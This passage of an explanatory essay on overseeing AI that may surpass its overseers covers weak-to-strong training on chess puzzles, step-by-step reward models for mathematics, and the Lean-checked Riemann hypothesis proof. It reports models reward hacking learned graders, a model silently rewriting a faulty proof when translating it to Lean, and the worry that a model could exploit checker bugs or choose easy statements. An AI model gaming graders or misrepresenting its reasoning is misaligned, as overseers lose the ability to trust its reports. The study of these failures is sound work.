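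The largest student did better with filtered labels than with correct solutions, mainly because the filter favoured easier puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the same puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the teacher's moves. Also, some of the teacher's supposed errors were good moves that the answer key didn't list, and Stockfish often rated them above the official solution.

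The most surprising result is that the largest student trained on random labels nearly matched the one trained on correct solutions, even though more than 90% of the random labels were presumably wrong. One likely reason is that even bad labels could teach the students the answer format, so they could then use whatever chess they already knew. The untrained models had scored zero, often because they failed to write a valid move.

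Filtering worked less well in another family of models, OLMo 2, whose teacher solved 28.5% of puzzles. The 13-billion-parameter student solved 41.5% after training on filtered labels and 54.5% after training on correct solutions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report a recovery of 76%, measured from the untrained student's score of zero. Measuring from the teacher's score, as Burns and colleagues do, gives (41.5 − 28.5)/(54.5 − 28.5) = 50%.

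The trust function has to learn from a fair number of questions that resemble the new ones and that somebody can already answer correctly. A trust function trained on a large set of multiple-choice questions worked well on other multiple-choice tests, but one trained on chess was hardly better than chance at picking out correct answers to general-knowledge questions.

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used science questions with known answers to train the student to predict whether it could answer a question correctly. When the predicted probability was above 80%, they trained the student on its own answer. Otherwise they trained it on the teacher's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

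The tests used language tasks, not chess. With a 1.8-billion-parameter teacher and a 14-billion-parameter student, the share of the gap recovered rose from 45% to 71% on science questions, from 18% to 41% on yes-or-no reading questions, and from 21% to 45% on questions about everyday situations. But the student's judgement of its own knowledge didn't carry over to school mathematics, where it was slightly worse than chance at telling questions it could answer from those it couldn't. Using the method there would let the student overrule its teacher at the wrong times and learn its own wrong answers.

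### Teachers who keep making the same mistake

A student can more easily avoid copying its teacher's errors when they are random than when they follow a pattern. Imagine two teachers who each label 1,000 similar yes-or-no positions and get 60% right. The first makes mistakes at random, so a student that looks for a single rule covering all the positions will find the right one and could score 100%. The second is wrong about every position that involves a sacrifice, which is 40% of the total, so a student can learn that pattern exactly and score 60%. The performance gap recovered is 100% with the first teacher and zero with the second, though the teachers are equally accurate.

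More labels help the first student but hurt the second, because they make the false rule about sacrifices look better supported. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses these limits theoretically, deriving bounds on the student's error that depend on how well the teacher generalises and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. It also warns that a student trained for too long may begin to fit the teacher's mistakes.

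Filtering could catch a systematic mistake if the teacher's activations look different when it makes one, and if the labelled examples include enough of these mistakes. If the examples contain no sacrifices, the filter may approve the teacher's confident errors about them. The preference for easier puzzles is also a problem, because the discarded puzzles may be the ones that need an unfamiliar strategy.

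Burns and colleagues warned that human overseers may be harder to learn from safely than the small models in their experiments. A future model will have been trained on a great deal of human writing and may easily predict what a person would say, including the person's errors. The student models in the experiments had less basis for predicting a small language model's errors. A grandmaster who dislikes bishop moves that look pointless will probably mark most of them down, and a model trained on those marks could learn to reproduce the grandmaster's taste perfectly.

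## Mathematics: grading each step of a solution

Mathematics should be a good subject for rewarding reasoning one step at a time, because a line of algebra either follows from the lines before it or doesn't. A grandmaster's criticism of a quiet bishop move, by contrast, is partly a matter of taste. Researchers first had people grade the steps, and have since given more and more of the grading to models.

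### People mark the steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared rewards for a model's steps with rewards for its answers on grade-school word problems. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that was false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. The researchers trained a process reward model on 1,560 marked solutions.

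A model rewarded only for final answers got 23.5% of them wrong, about the same as the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate human-written solutions. But 19.8% of its correct answers came with a faulty step, compared with 11.4% for the model trained by imitation. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, he goes out three times a day, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote the false step "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled six to get the correct answer, 12.

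When the researchers used the process reward model to choose among 96 of the imitator's attempts, the share of correct answers with a faulty step fell to 3.5%. Even on problems this simple, the figures depend on who marks the solutions. The 11.4% is an average over annotators, and it would be 4.8% if both annotators had to find a mistake and 18.0% if one was enough.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tried the method on harder competition problems with far more labels. They had people label about 800,000 steps as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers mostly chose solutions with wrong answers that the current reward model scored highly, since these had to contain a mistake the reward model was missing.

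The trained model estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. Three steps rated 0.95 each give 0.95³ ≈ 0.86, while ten steps rated 0.98 each give 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82. A longer solution can therefore score slightly lower even when each of its steps is rated higher. Scoring each solution by its lowest-rated step would reverse the order in this example, but in practice the choice of scoring method made little difference.

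For each of 500 test problems, the process reward model picked one of 1,860 solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. Its pick had the right answer 78.2% of the time. On recent science and mathematics exams, it picked the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) said that this method trains a model to reason in ways people endorse. It also reported a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the method made the model both safer and better at mathematics. But the experiment trained only the grader. The model writing the solutions stayed fixed, so it could not learn what the grader would wrongly approve. The results show that steps people approve of are a good guide to right answers, but not that a model trained to win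 approval would reason well.

The method worked here because the labellers could judge each step. OpenAI had its model write solutions in short lines, and told labellers to mark a step negative if it contained a calculation they couldn't easily verify. It also gave them the correct final answer to each problem, and hired only people who agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of test questions.

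Checking steps takes less skill than finding them. One problem was to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which equals −√3. The model solved it in only 0.1% of attempts, because the solution needs several trigonometric identities in an order that is hard to guess. But anyone who knows the identities can check each line, and the process reward model picked out a valid solution. So an overseer can approve a strategy they would never have found, as long as they can follow each step.

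Grading each step isn't always possible. Uesato and colleagues give the example of designing a computer chip. A developer can reward a layout for its size and power consumption, but would need detailed expert knowledge to judge each decision that led to it.

### Two meanings of a good step

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with a calculation similar to AlphaGo's estimates of who would win. They defined a good step as one with the potential to lead to the known answer. To measure this, they had a model finish the solution several times from a given step and counted how many of these continuations reached that answer.

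Whether a step is valid is different from whether it makes success more likely. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) call these properties "correctness" and "value", and point out that a logically correct step may not make success more likely.

Suppose a model could write any of three next steps in a solution. A conventional step leads to the right answer in 4 of 10 continuations. An odd-looking but valid substitution leads to it in 7 of 10, though the grader marks it down because they can't see the point of it. A third step contains a false statement, yet 6 of 10 continuations reach the right answer because the model usually corrects the statement later.

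| Next step | Grader's mark | Share of continuations that succeed | Does any continuation succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 1 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Odd-looking but valid | 0 | 0.7 | Yes |
| False, usually corrected later | 0 | 0.6 | Yes |

Rewarding the grader's mark favours the conventional step, though a trainer should want to favour the odd-looking one. Rewarding the share of continuations that succeed does that, but it also ranks the false step above the conventional one. Ten continuations per step are also too few to be sure of the order, since the gap between 0.7 and 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.21 and could easily be due to chance.

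Wang, Li and colleagues trained their reward model on the simpler label in the last column, which counts a step as good if any continuation succeeds. A step is therefore more likely to pass as the number of continuations grows. A wrong step whose continuations reach the right answer by luck 10% of the time would pass 34% of the time with 4 continuations and 81% of the time with 16. On 160 steps that the researchers marked by hand, the labels were 86% accurate with 4 continuations and less accurate with more.

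Sampling doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of a step, but its results depend on the ability of the model that writes the continuations. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) notes that a correct step can count as wrong just because that model fails to finish the problem. A weak model might be unable to continue from the odd-looking substitution, and its failures would count against a good step. The method also needs a known answer, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out, so any mistake in the answer key carries over to the grades for the steps.

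Defining a correct step by whether it can lead to the right answer can make false statements count as correct. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) observes that earlier work had no formal definition, and proposes that a step is correct if at least one solution with the right answer contains it. By that definition, "there are 2 days in a day" is a correct step, because a solution can include it and still reach the right answer.

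*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes graders trained on each kind of label. The grader trained on sampled continuations was best at choosing among eight solutions but worst at finding errors, even though it had the most training data. The grader trained on human labels was best at finding errors, with the least data. An overseer who wants to know whether the reasoning is sound, and not just which answer to pick, still has reason to pay for human judgement.

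The *Math-Shepherd* experiments also show a grader falling behind the model it supervises. Reinforcement learning with step rewards raised a small model's score on competition problems from 28.6% to 33.0%, while training with a reward model that judged whole solutions raised it to 31.3%. Before this training, using the step grader to choose among 256 solutions scored 37.3%, compared with 35.1% for taking the most common answer. Afterwards, the step grader did worse than the most common answer, scoring 41.1% compared with 42.3%. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the original grader was no longer good enough for the improved model. They also found that using a small grader to choose among a larger model's solutions did worse than taking the most common answer.

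### Why DeepSeek-R1 went back to answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, but abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists DeepSeek's reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a model to judge the steps leads to reward hacking, and the developers then have to keep retraining the judge. For R1-Zero, the first version, DeepSeek instead used simple rules to check the final answer and the format.

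The worry about reward hacking had some basis in experience, since *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports reward hacking with another learned grader, which scored answers for helpfulness. A model trained against such a grader can earn higher scores while getting worse at difficult reasoning.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern across later research. Process reward models often help to choose among finished solutions, but their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear, probably because a model in training can adapt to the grader's mistakes.

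DeepSeek called reward hacking inevitable with such graders, but later work suggests it can be managed. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model check each step of a solution 16 times without knowing the answer, and took the majority verdict on each step. They trained a grader on these checks and used its overall verdict on each solution as a reward. The resulting model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a model rewarded for matching the answer key. The model also found ways to exploit the grader, which the researchers had to block.

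Withholding the answer from the checkers also improved the labels, because checkers that knew it tended to judge the steps by the result, as Yeadon and colleagues' monitors did in physics.

### Grading proofs

In November 2025, DeepSeek returned to grading reasoning because it wanted a model that could write proofs. A proof problem states its conclusion in advance, so a model could end any argument with that conclusion, and a grader who checked only the last line couldn't tell whether the proof was valid.

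In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts score proofs written by a model. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small gaps or errors got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. They then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score. If the expert gave s and the verifier predicted s′, the verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|.

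This reward has a loophole. A verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 earns full marks even if it has invented all the faults it lists. To close it, experts also scored the verifier's criticisms, and the researchers trained a second checker on those scores. It judges whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's new reward was

reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × quality of the criticisms,

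so a correct score supported by invented faults now earned nothing. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. That improvement is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because the second checker measured it and the verifier had been trained to satisfy that checker.

The verifier could now reward a model for writing proofs. When Shao and colleagues had this model assess its own proofs, it tended to rate them correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore based the reward on both the proof's score, with a weight of 0.76, and the accuracy of the model's self-assessment, with a weight of 0.24. Suppose the verifier scores a proof at 0.5. If the model rates the proof as perfect, its reward is at most 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.50. If it describes the flaws accurately, its reward is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24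 × 1 = 0.62. If it fixes the flaws and correctly rates the proof as complete, its reward is 1.

As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and experts took longer to find them, so Shao and colleagues gradually automated the labelling. They had the verifier review each new proof many times. Whenever a review reported a fault, they ran several further checks and used a vote among the results to decide whether the fault was real. If enough of the reviews giving the lowest score were confirmed, the proof got that score. If no reported fault was confirmed, the proof got 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

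The procedure depends on a fault being easier to confirm than to find. Nobody can confirm the absence of faults in the same way, so a proof gets full marks when a search for errors finds none. Suppose each check has a 20% chance of spotting a particular error, independently of the others. Eight checks would all miss it about 17% of the time, and 64 checks less than once in a million. But if the verifier can't recognise that kind of error, all 64 checks will miss it.

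For the hardest problems, the finished system kept revising its proofs until one passed 64 checks or it ran out of attempts. Human experts then graded the best proofs and judged that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. When the system failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof. The verifier's standards had evidently stayed close to the experts' on competition problems. This kind of test can't show whether they would stay close on proofs that experts can't grade.

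### Errors that graders pass

Other step graders are much less reliable. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (June 2026), Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues reported that Qwen-PRM-7B, a leading step grader, passed 69.3% of the wrong steps in a standard test. The table compares it with other graders and with a version retrained using their method, PRISM.

| Grader | Wrong steps passed | Correct steps rejected |
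|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B retrained with PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 49.1% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 17.1% |
| GenPRM-7B | 26.1% | 47.8% |

One cause is that most steps in the training data are correct (73% in OpenAI's dataset). Even a failed solution usually contains many good steps before its first mistake. A grader can therefore do well in training by approving anything that sounds plausible.

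OpenAI's own grader missed such an error. In the problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The task was to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The model counted 30 possible outcomes and reasoned that, with five colours, there were five ways to swap balls of the same colour, which gives 1/6. But Bob has two balls of the colour Alice sent and can return either, so there are ten ways and the answer is 1/3.

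Agrawal and colleagues argue that passing wrong work does more harm than rejecting good work. Suppose a fraction p of a model's solutions are correct, and the grader passes every correct solution and a fraction α of the wrong ones. If the trainer samples many solutions and keeps one that passes, the chance that it is correct approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α).

With p = 0.3 and α = 0.2, this is about 68%, no matter how many solutions the trainer samples. If the grader instead rejected some correct solutions but passed no wrong ones, more sampling would eventually produce a correct solution that passed.

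This argument treats all correct solutions as interchangeable. If a grader consistently rejects one unfamiliar method, sampling will still find right answers by other methods, but training will discourage the unfamiliar one. The formula doesn't account for this loss, which is serious when the unfamiliar method is better than any the overseer knows.

PRISM may make this problem worse. It trains the grader to prefer a correct next step to a wrong one, but many of its "wrong" steps are taken from later in the same solution. For example, stating the root of a quadratic equation before simplifying the equation counts as an error, even if the root is right. This teaches the grader to require intermediate working, but also to penalise valid steps that skip it. Training on pairs of steps raised the share of correct steps that the grader rejected from 4.3% to 7.2%, and adding the out-of-order steps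 raised it to 12.7%.

A stricter rule for accepting work can also reduce the errors that pass. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) tested models on university-level proofs and accepted a proof only if all eight runs of a verifier approved it. On 94 proofs kept out of training, requiring all eight approvals raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%. The share of valid proofs accepted fell slightly, from 81.4% to 79.4%.

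If the eight runs had made independent mistakes, almost no invalid proof would have passed all of them, and only about 19% of valid proofs would have. Both pass rates fell far less than this, so the runs must mostly have made the same mistakes. Repeating a check is useful, but it adds much less assurance than the same number of independent checks would.

### Valid work that graders reject

Kong and colleagues also tested how well general-purpose models graded 888 proofs that experts had already judged. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 95 of the valid proofs, about a fifth of them. In 94 of these cases it was too strict, often treating a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. Claude Opus 4.8 was too lenient, accepting 96% of valid proofs but also 62% of invalid ones.

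On problems used to test both proof writing and grading, the models that wrote better proofs tended to reject more of the invalid proofs but also more of the valid ones. The balance of training examples also affected grading. When Kong and colleagues added difficult, mostly invalid proofs to their verifier's training data, the share of valid proofs it accepted fell to 56.8%. It rose to 81.4% after they added flawed proofs that models had repaired.

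These studies give little evidence on whether graders reject valid work more often when it is unusual, because none of them sorts valid steps or proofs by how unfamiliar they are. The rejected equivalent formulations are the closest evidence, but a formulation can differ from the grader's without being new. The trigonometry solution is mild evidence that graders can accept unusual work, since OpenAI's grader approved it even though the model found it only once in a thousand attempts. But OpenAI chose that example to show a success, and each of its steps was familiar.

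The way researchers collect labels could affect how often graders reject unusual but valid solutions. Uesato and colleagues showed labellers a reference solution, whereas Lightman and colleagues withheld it so that labellers wouldn't favour one route. Researchers could measure the effect by comparing how often graders reject common and rare valid solutions. Without that comparison, a grader that rejects 5% of valid solutions might be making occasional random mistakes, or it might be rejecting almost every new idea.

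With a formal check, the decision would not depend on the grader's taste. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes training a grader of written proofs on step labels based on Lean. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, even steps that look strange to a person.

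## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof computers have checked and people cannot yet follow

On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with almost no comments. It came with no readable paper, only a four-page note that described the mathematics in fragments. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that Alpöge himself had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. A day after the release, the communities that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified the proof as correct.

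The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1 this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. The zeros matter because they determine how far the primes can stray from their expected pattern. For example, a standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to a trillion. The true number is about 37.6 billion. If the hypothesis holds, the estimate can be off by at most about 1.1 million, and in fact it is off by about 38,000. Alpöge's release also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which do a similar job for primes of a particular kind, such as those ending in 7.

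### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof is a proof that has been checked, in practice by a computer, all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking. It accepts a step only if the step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results by one of a fixed set of rules.

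Suppose we want to prove that the square of an even number is even. A number n is even if n = 2k for some whole number k. The proof has to supply a whole number that gives n² when doubled, and 2k² works because n² = (2k)² = 2 × 2k². The kernel checks that 2k² is a whole number and that each rearrangement follows from a rule of arithmetic. If the proof supplied k² instead, the kernel would reject it. The check doesn't depend on why anyone chose 2k², and it works the same way for a proof with millions of steps whose overall strategy nobody understands. Unlike a learned grader, the kernel won't reject a valid proof because of its notation.

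Proofs can also use results from Mathlib, Lean's community library, which has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Until recently people had to write formal proofs by hand. Hales cites the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, which took about 20 work-years to formalise. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines.

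### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog that gives four questions to ask about any Lean proof, particularly one written by AI. Does the formal statement match the intended one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Does it exploit a bug in the checker? Buzzard warned that many of the Lean proofs OpenAI had released in October had not yet been put through all four checks.

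Compiling the code means getting Lean to process every file without an error, which can be difficult simply because there is so much of it. When Buzzard tried to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores. He also ran the code in a sandbox, since AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement of 21 November, reports that dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code and got the same exported proof.

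Lean code can compile without proving what its author claims. Lean's placeholder "sorry" lets an unproved statement stand, and an author can add an axiom or redefine a term to make the theorem trivial. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Two independent programs compared that statement with the theorem Alpöge had proved, and both found an exact match. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

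A bug in the kernel is more worrying, because a model trained to get proofs accepted might learn to exploit it. This would be reward hacking against the one part of the system that everybody trusts. Lean had a bug of this kind in 2026. The communities therefore also ran the exported proof through several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. A false proof would have had to pass all of them. The checkers could still share a flaw in Lean's logic itself, but two of them come with a formal proof, relative to ordinary set theory, that they can't accept a false result.

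The Lean and Mathlib communities concluded that the proof met all four of Buzzard's criteria and said they had "full confidence" in it. Some of the slowest checks were still running on 22 November, according to Maier, but none had rejected the proof.

### Reading the statement

Programs can answer most of these questions, but a person has to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Buzzard gives an example of a statement that looks right but is false. Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

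People would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. If someone had restricted Fermat's Last Theorem to exponents divisible by 4, the result would be true, Fermat could have proved it, and Lean would accept the proof.

In Mathlib, the Riemann hypothesis is the statement that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no true value there, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how people wrote this statement for Mathlib. They wrote it well before there was a proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have shaped it to make the problem easier.

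The statements about Dirichlet L-functions come from Alpöge's release, so they need more care. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. Two of them cover only zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0. Both would be false with "greater than or equal to", because they would then include zeros whose real part is exactly 0.

Checking the statements of other theorems takes far more reading. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a result that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Buzzard says its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he has met nobody who claims to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This is good evidence against mistakes in the definitions that would make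 the theorem false, but not against mistakes that would make it too easy to prove. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem.

Volunteers found a useful way to test the definitions behind the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians already knew that it is equivalent to Robin's inequality, which says that for every n above 5,040 the divisors of n add up to less than

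eᵞ × n × ln(ln n), where eᵞ ≈ 1.781.

For n = 10,080 the divisors add up to 39,312 and the limit is about 39,878. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation to derive this inequality in Lean. Someone who doesn't trust the formal definition of the zeta function can read a statement about adding up divisors instead.

### Checked theorems and unchecked explanations

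An overseer who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true now has an excellent answer. Understanding why it is true is a separate matter, and AI-assisted proofs vary a great deal in how well people understand them. On the day of the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three new results by how "digested" they were (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The most digested was a proof that a solution of the Euler equations for an idealised fluid can break down in finite time, which had both a human-readable paper and a Lean version. Next was a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity. Its general strategy was clear, but it still needed a properly written paper. Alpöge's proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

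A readable paper with a Lean proof attached may seem to offer both certainty and understanding. But Lean checks only the Lean version, and an AI that translates a written argument into Lean can change it on the way. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a simple problem, to prove that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. At x = 0 that product is −1, whereas p(0) = 1. The model returned a Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that the proof had compiled might conclude that the original argument was sound.

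Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI announced in September, a different result from the one on Tao's list. One step in the written paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it needs m + 5. In another step, which bounds an effect of the fluid's pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method.

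These differences don't cast doubt on the theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The extra derivative may be harmless, since the functions can be differentiated any number of times. Human formalisers also change arguments when another version is more convenient. But a reader can't assume that Lean has checked the argument in the paper.

The incentives explain why, since the AI revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and any valid proof of the theorem will do. If the written argument contains an error, the easiest way to succeed is to find another argument. This is the problem of faithfulness again, because the written proof is the stated reason but the Lean proof is what actually supports the conclusion. Rewarding the AI for the Lean proof gives it no incentive to make the written proof match.

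Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the task is harder than the unsolvable halting problem. This is a worst-case result, and experts can still compare a particular paper with its Lean version, as Bastounis and colleagues did, though this is slow.

### Whether a proof has to be understood

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof should be something mathematicians can understand and share. In their view, proofs have a special status because a mathematician can, in principle, check every step alone, and so have reasons to believe the theorem that don't depend on anyone else's word. A mathematician can't do this with seventeen million lines of code that nobody can follow.

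De Toffoli and Duede grant that mathematicians often rely on one another for results outside their own field, and that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes. Errors in a readable proof can also go unnoticed for a long time. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another expert had been reading it for months. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that within about eight hours several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft.

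Anyone with a suitable computer can rerun the Lean check, so accepting the result takes less trust in other people than De Toffoli and Duede suggest. Their stronger complaint is that rerunning the check gives a person no idea why the theorem is true or how to prove the next one.

Mathematicians who accept the certificate mostly agree that this is missing. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) called the result amazing, repeated that "understanding is the goal", and expected mathematicians to reach it collectively. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also expected the proof to stand, but thought distilling its ideas would take years.

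The two camps disagree less about the facts than about what a proof is for. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and the certificate is enough for someone who wants to rely on one of them. But much of the value of a famous problem has come from the methods people invent while working on it. The mathematics communicator Grant Sanderson, in *If math is more than proof* (2026), describes a common view that proofs were always a proxy for human understanding, and that they stop being a useful proxy when a machine can produce them without that understanding. Sanderson would give academic credit for good explanations as well as proofs. Tao (2026) had warned in September that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances, and he thought the answer itself would make little difference to practical work such as weather prediction.

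### Toward a readable account

Volunteers first tried to shrink the proof by deleting code that the final theorem didn't use. This removed at most about 8% of it, and the trimmed version never compiled. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument makes up 6.6% of the original code. The rest builds the tools it needs, including a lot of established mathematics that Mathlib lacked.

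Rewriting the proof worked far better than deleting parts of it. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a compact version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000 lines, with explanations and a guide. The compact version builds in an hour or two on a 12-core machine, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful server. It proves the same five theorems, and Rubinstein reported on 26 November that six kernels had accepted it.

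Jay estimates that the compact version corresponds to a readable proof of fewer than 1,300 pages. This assumes that the original would fill 250,000 pages, a figure from Alpöge's note. Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026) reports that Alpöge had already said this figure was a joke, so the estimate has little basis.

The outline of the argument is now fairly clear. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated guide to the Lean code, the proof shows that, for any small positive ε, a weighted sum over the primes up to x stays below x^(1/2 + 9ε) throughout certain long ranges of x. A zero of the zeta function with real part 0.6 would make this sum swing by roughly x^0.6. With ε = 0.01 the bound is x^0.59, which the swings would exceed for large enough x. The same reasoning rules out any zero with real part above 1/2. A known symmetry of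 the zeta function then rules out nontrivial zeros with real part below 1/2.

The ceiling is the hard part to prove. Its proof draws on several advanced areas of number theory and on long chains of theta lifts, a construction that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Rubinstein has written, with the help of three AI systems, a 265-page working guide meant to explain the proof in the style of classical number theory. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from an inequality of this kind, but the inequality depends on thirteen hypotheses that the guide doesn't prove outright. So as of late November, people could follow the end of the proof much better than the new part it depends on.

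Somebody will have to check that any finished written account matches the Lean proof, which is the problem Bastounis and colleagues describe. Alternatively, mathematicians could check the account on its own merits, like any other paper. They could also try to prove new theorems with its methods, as the grandmasters tried new puzzles after studying AlphaZero's moves.

### When the statement itself is in doubt

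An overseer could use the same method to approve an AI's plan without understanding it if people could state the plan's requirements in mathematics. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, told The Peterman Post that if people can express in mathematics what they care about in a program, they can verify it in Lean. Writing such requirements is often possible for software, where a programmer can specify what must hold before and after each instruction, but it is much harder for most plans, experiments and policies.

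Suppose an AI designs a flood barrier and supplies a Lean proof that it will hold back any surge of up to four metres. The proof must start from premises about the soil, the concrete and the force of the waves. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from these premises, but not that they are true. If there are ten premises, each independently 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Experiments have the same difficulty, since Lean could check the statistics of a drug trial but not whether the patients took their pills.

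The goal may be as uncertain as the premises. A barrier could hold back every four-metre surge but push the water into the next town. A policy that provably reduces recorded crime might do so by getting the police to record fewer crimes. In both cases the proof could be correct and the overseer would still have approved the wrong thing.

Mathematicians had agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis meant long before Claude helped to prove it. A new plan usually has no agreed statement to prove, and the AI that proposes the plan may have to help write one. If its reward depends on finding a proof, it has an incentive to choose a statement that is easy to prove. An overseer can catch this only if they know the plan well enough to see what the statement leaves out.

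## Approving plans before their results are known

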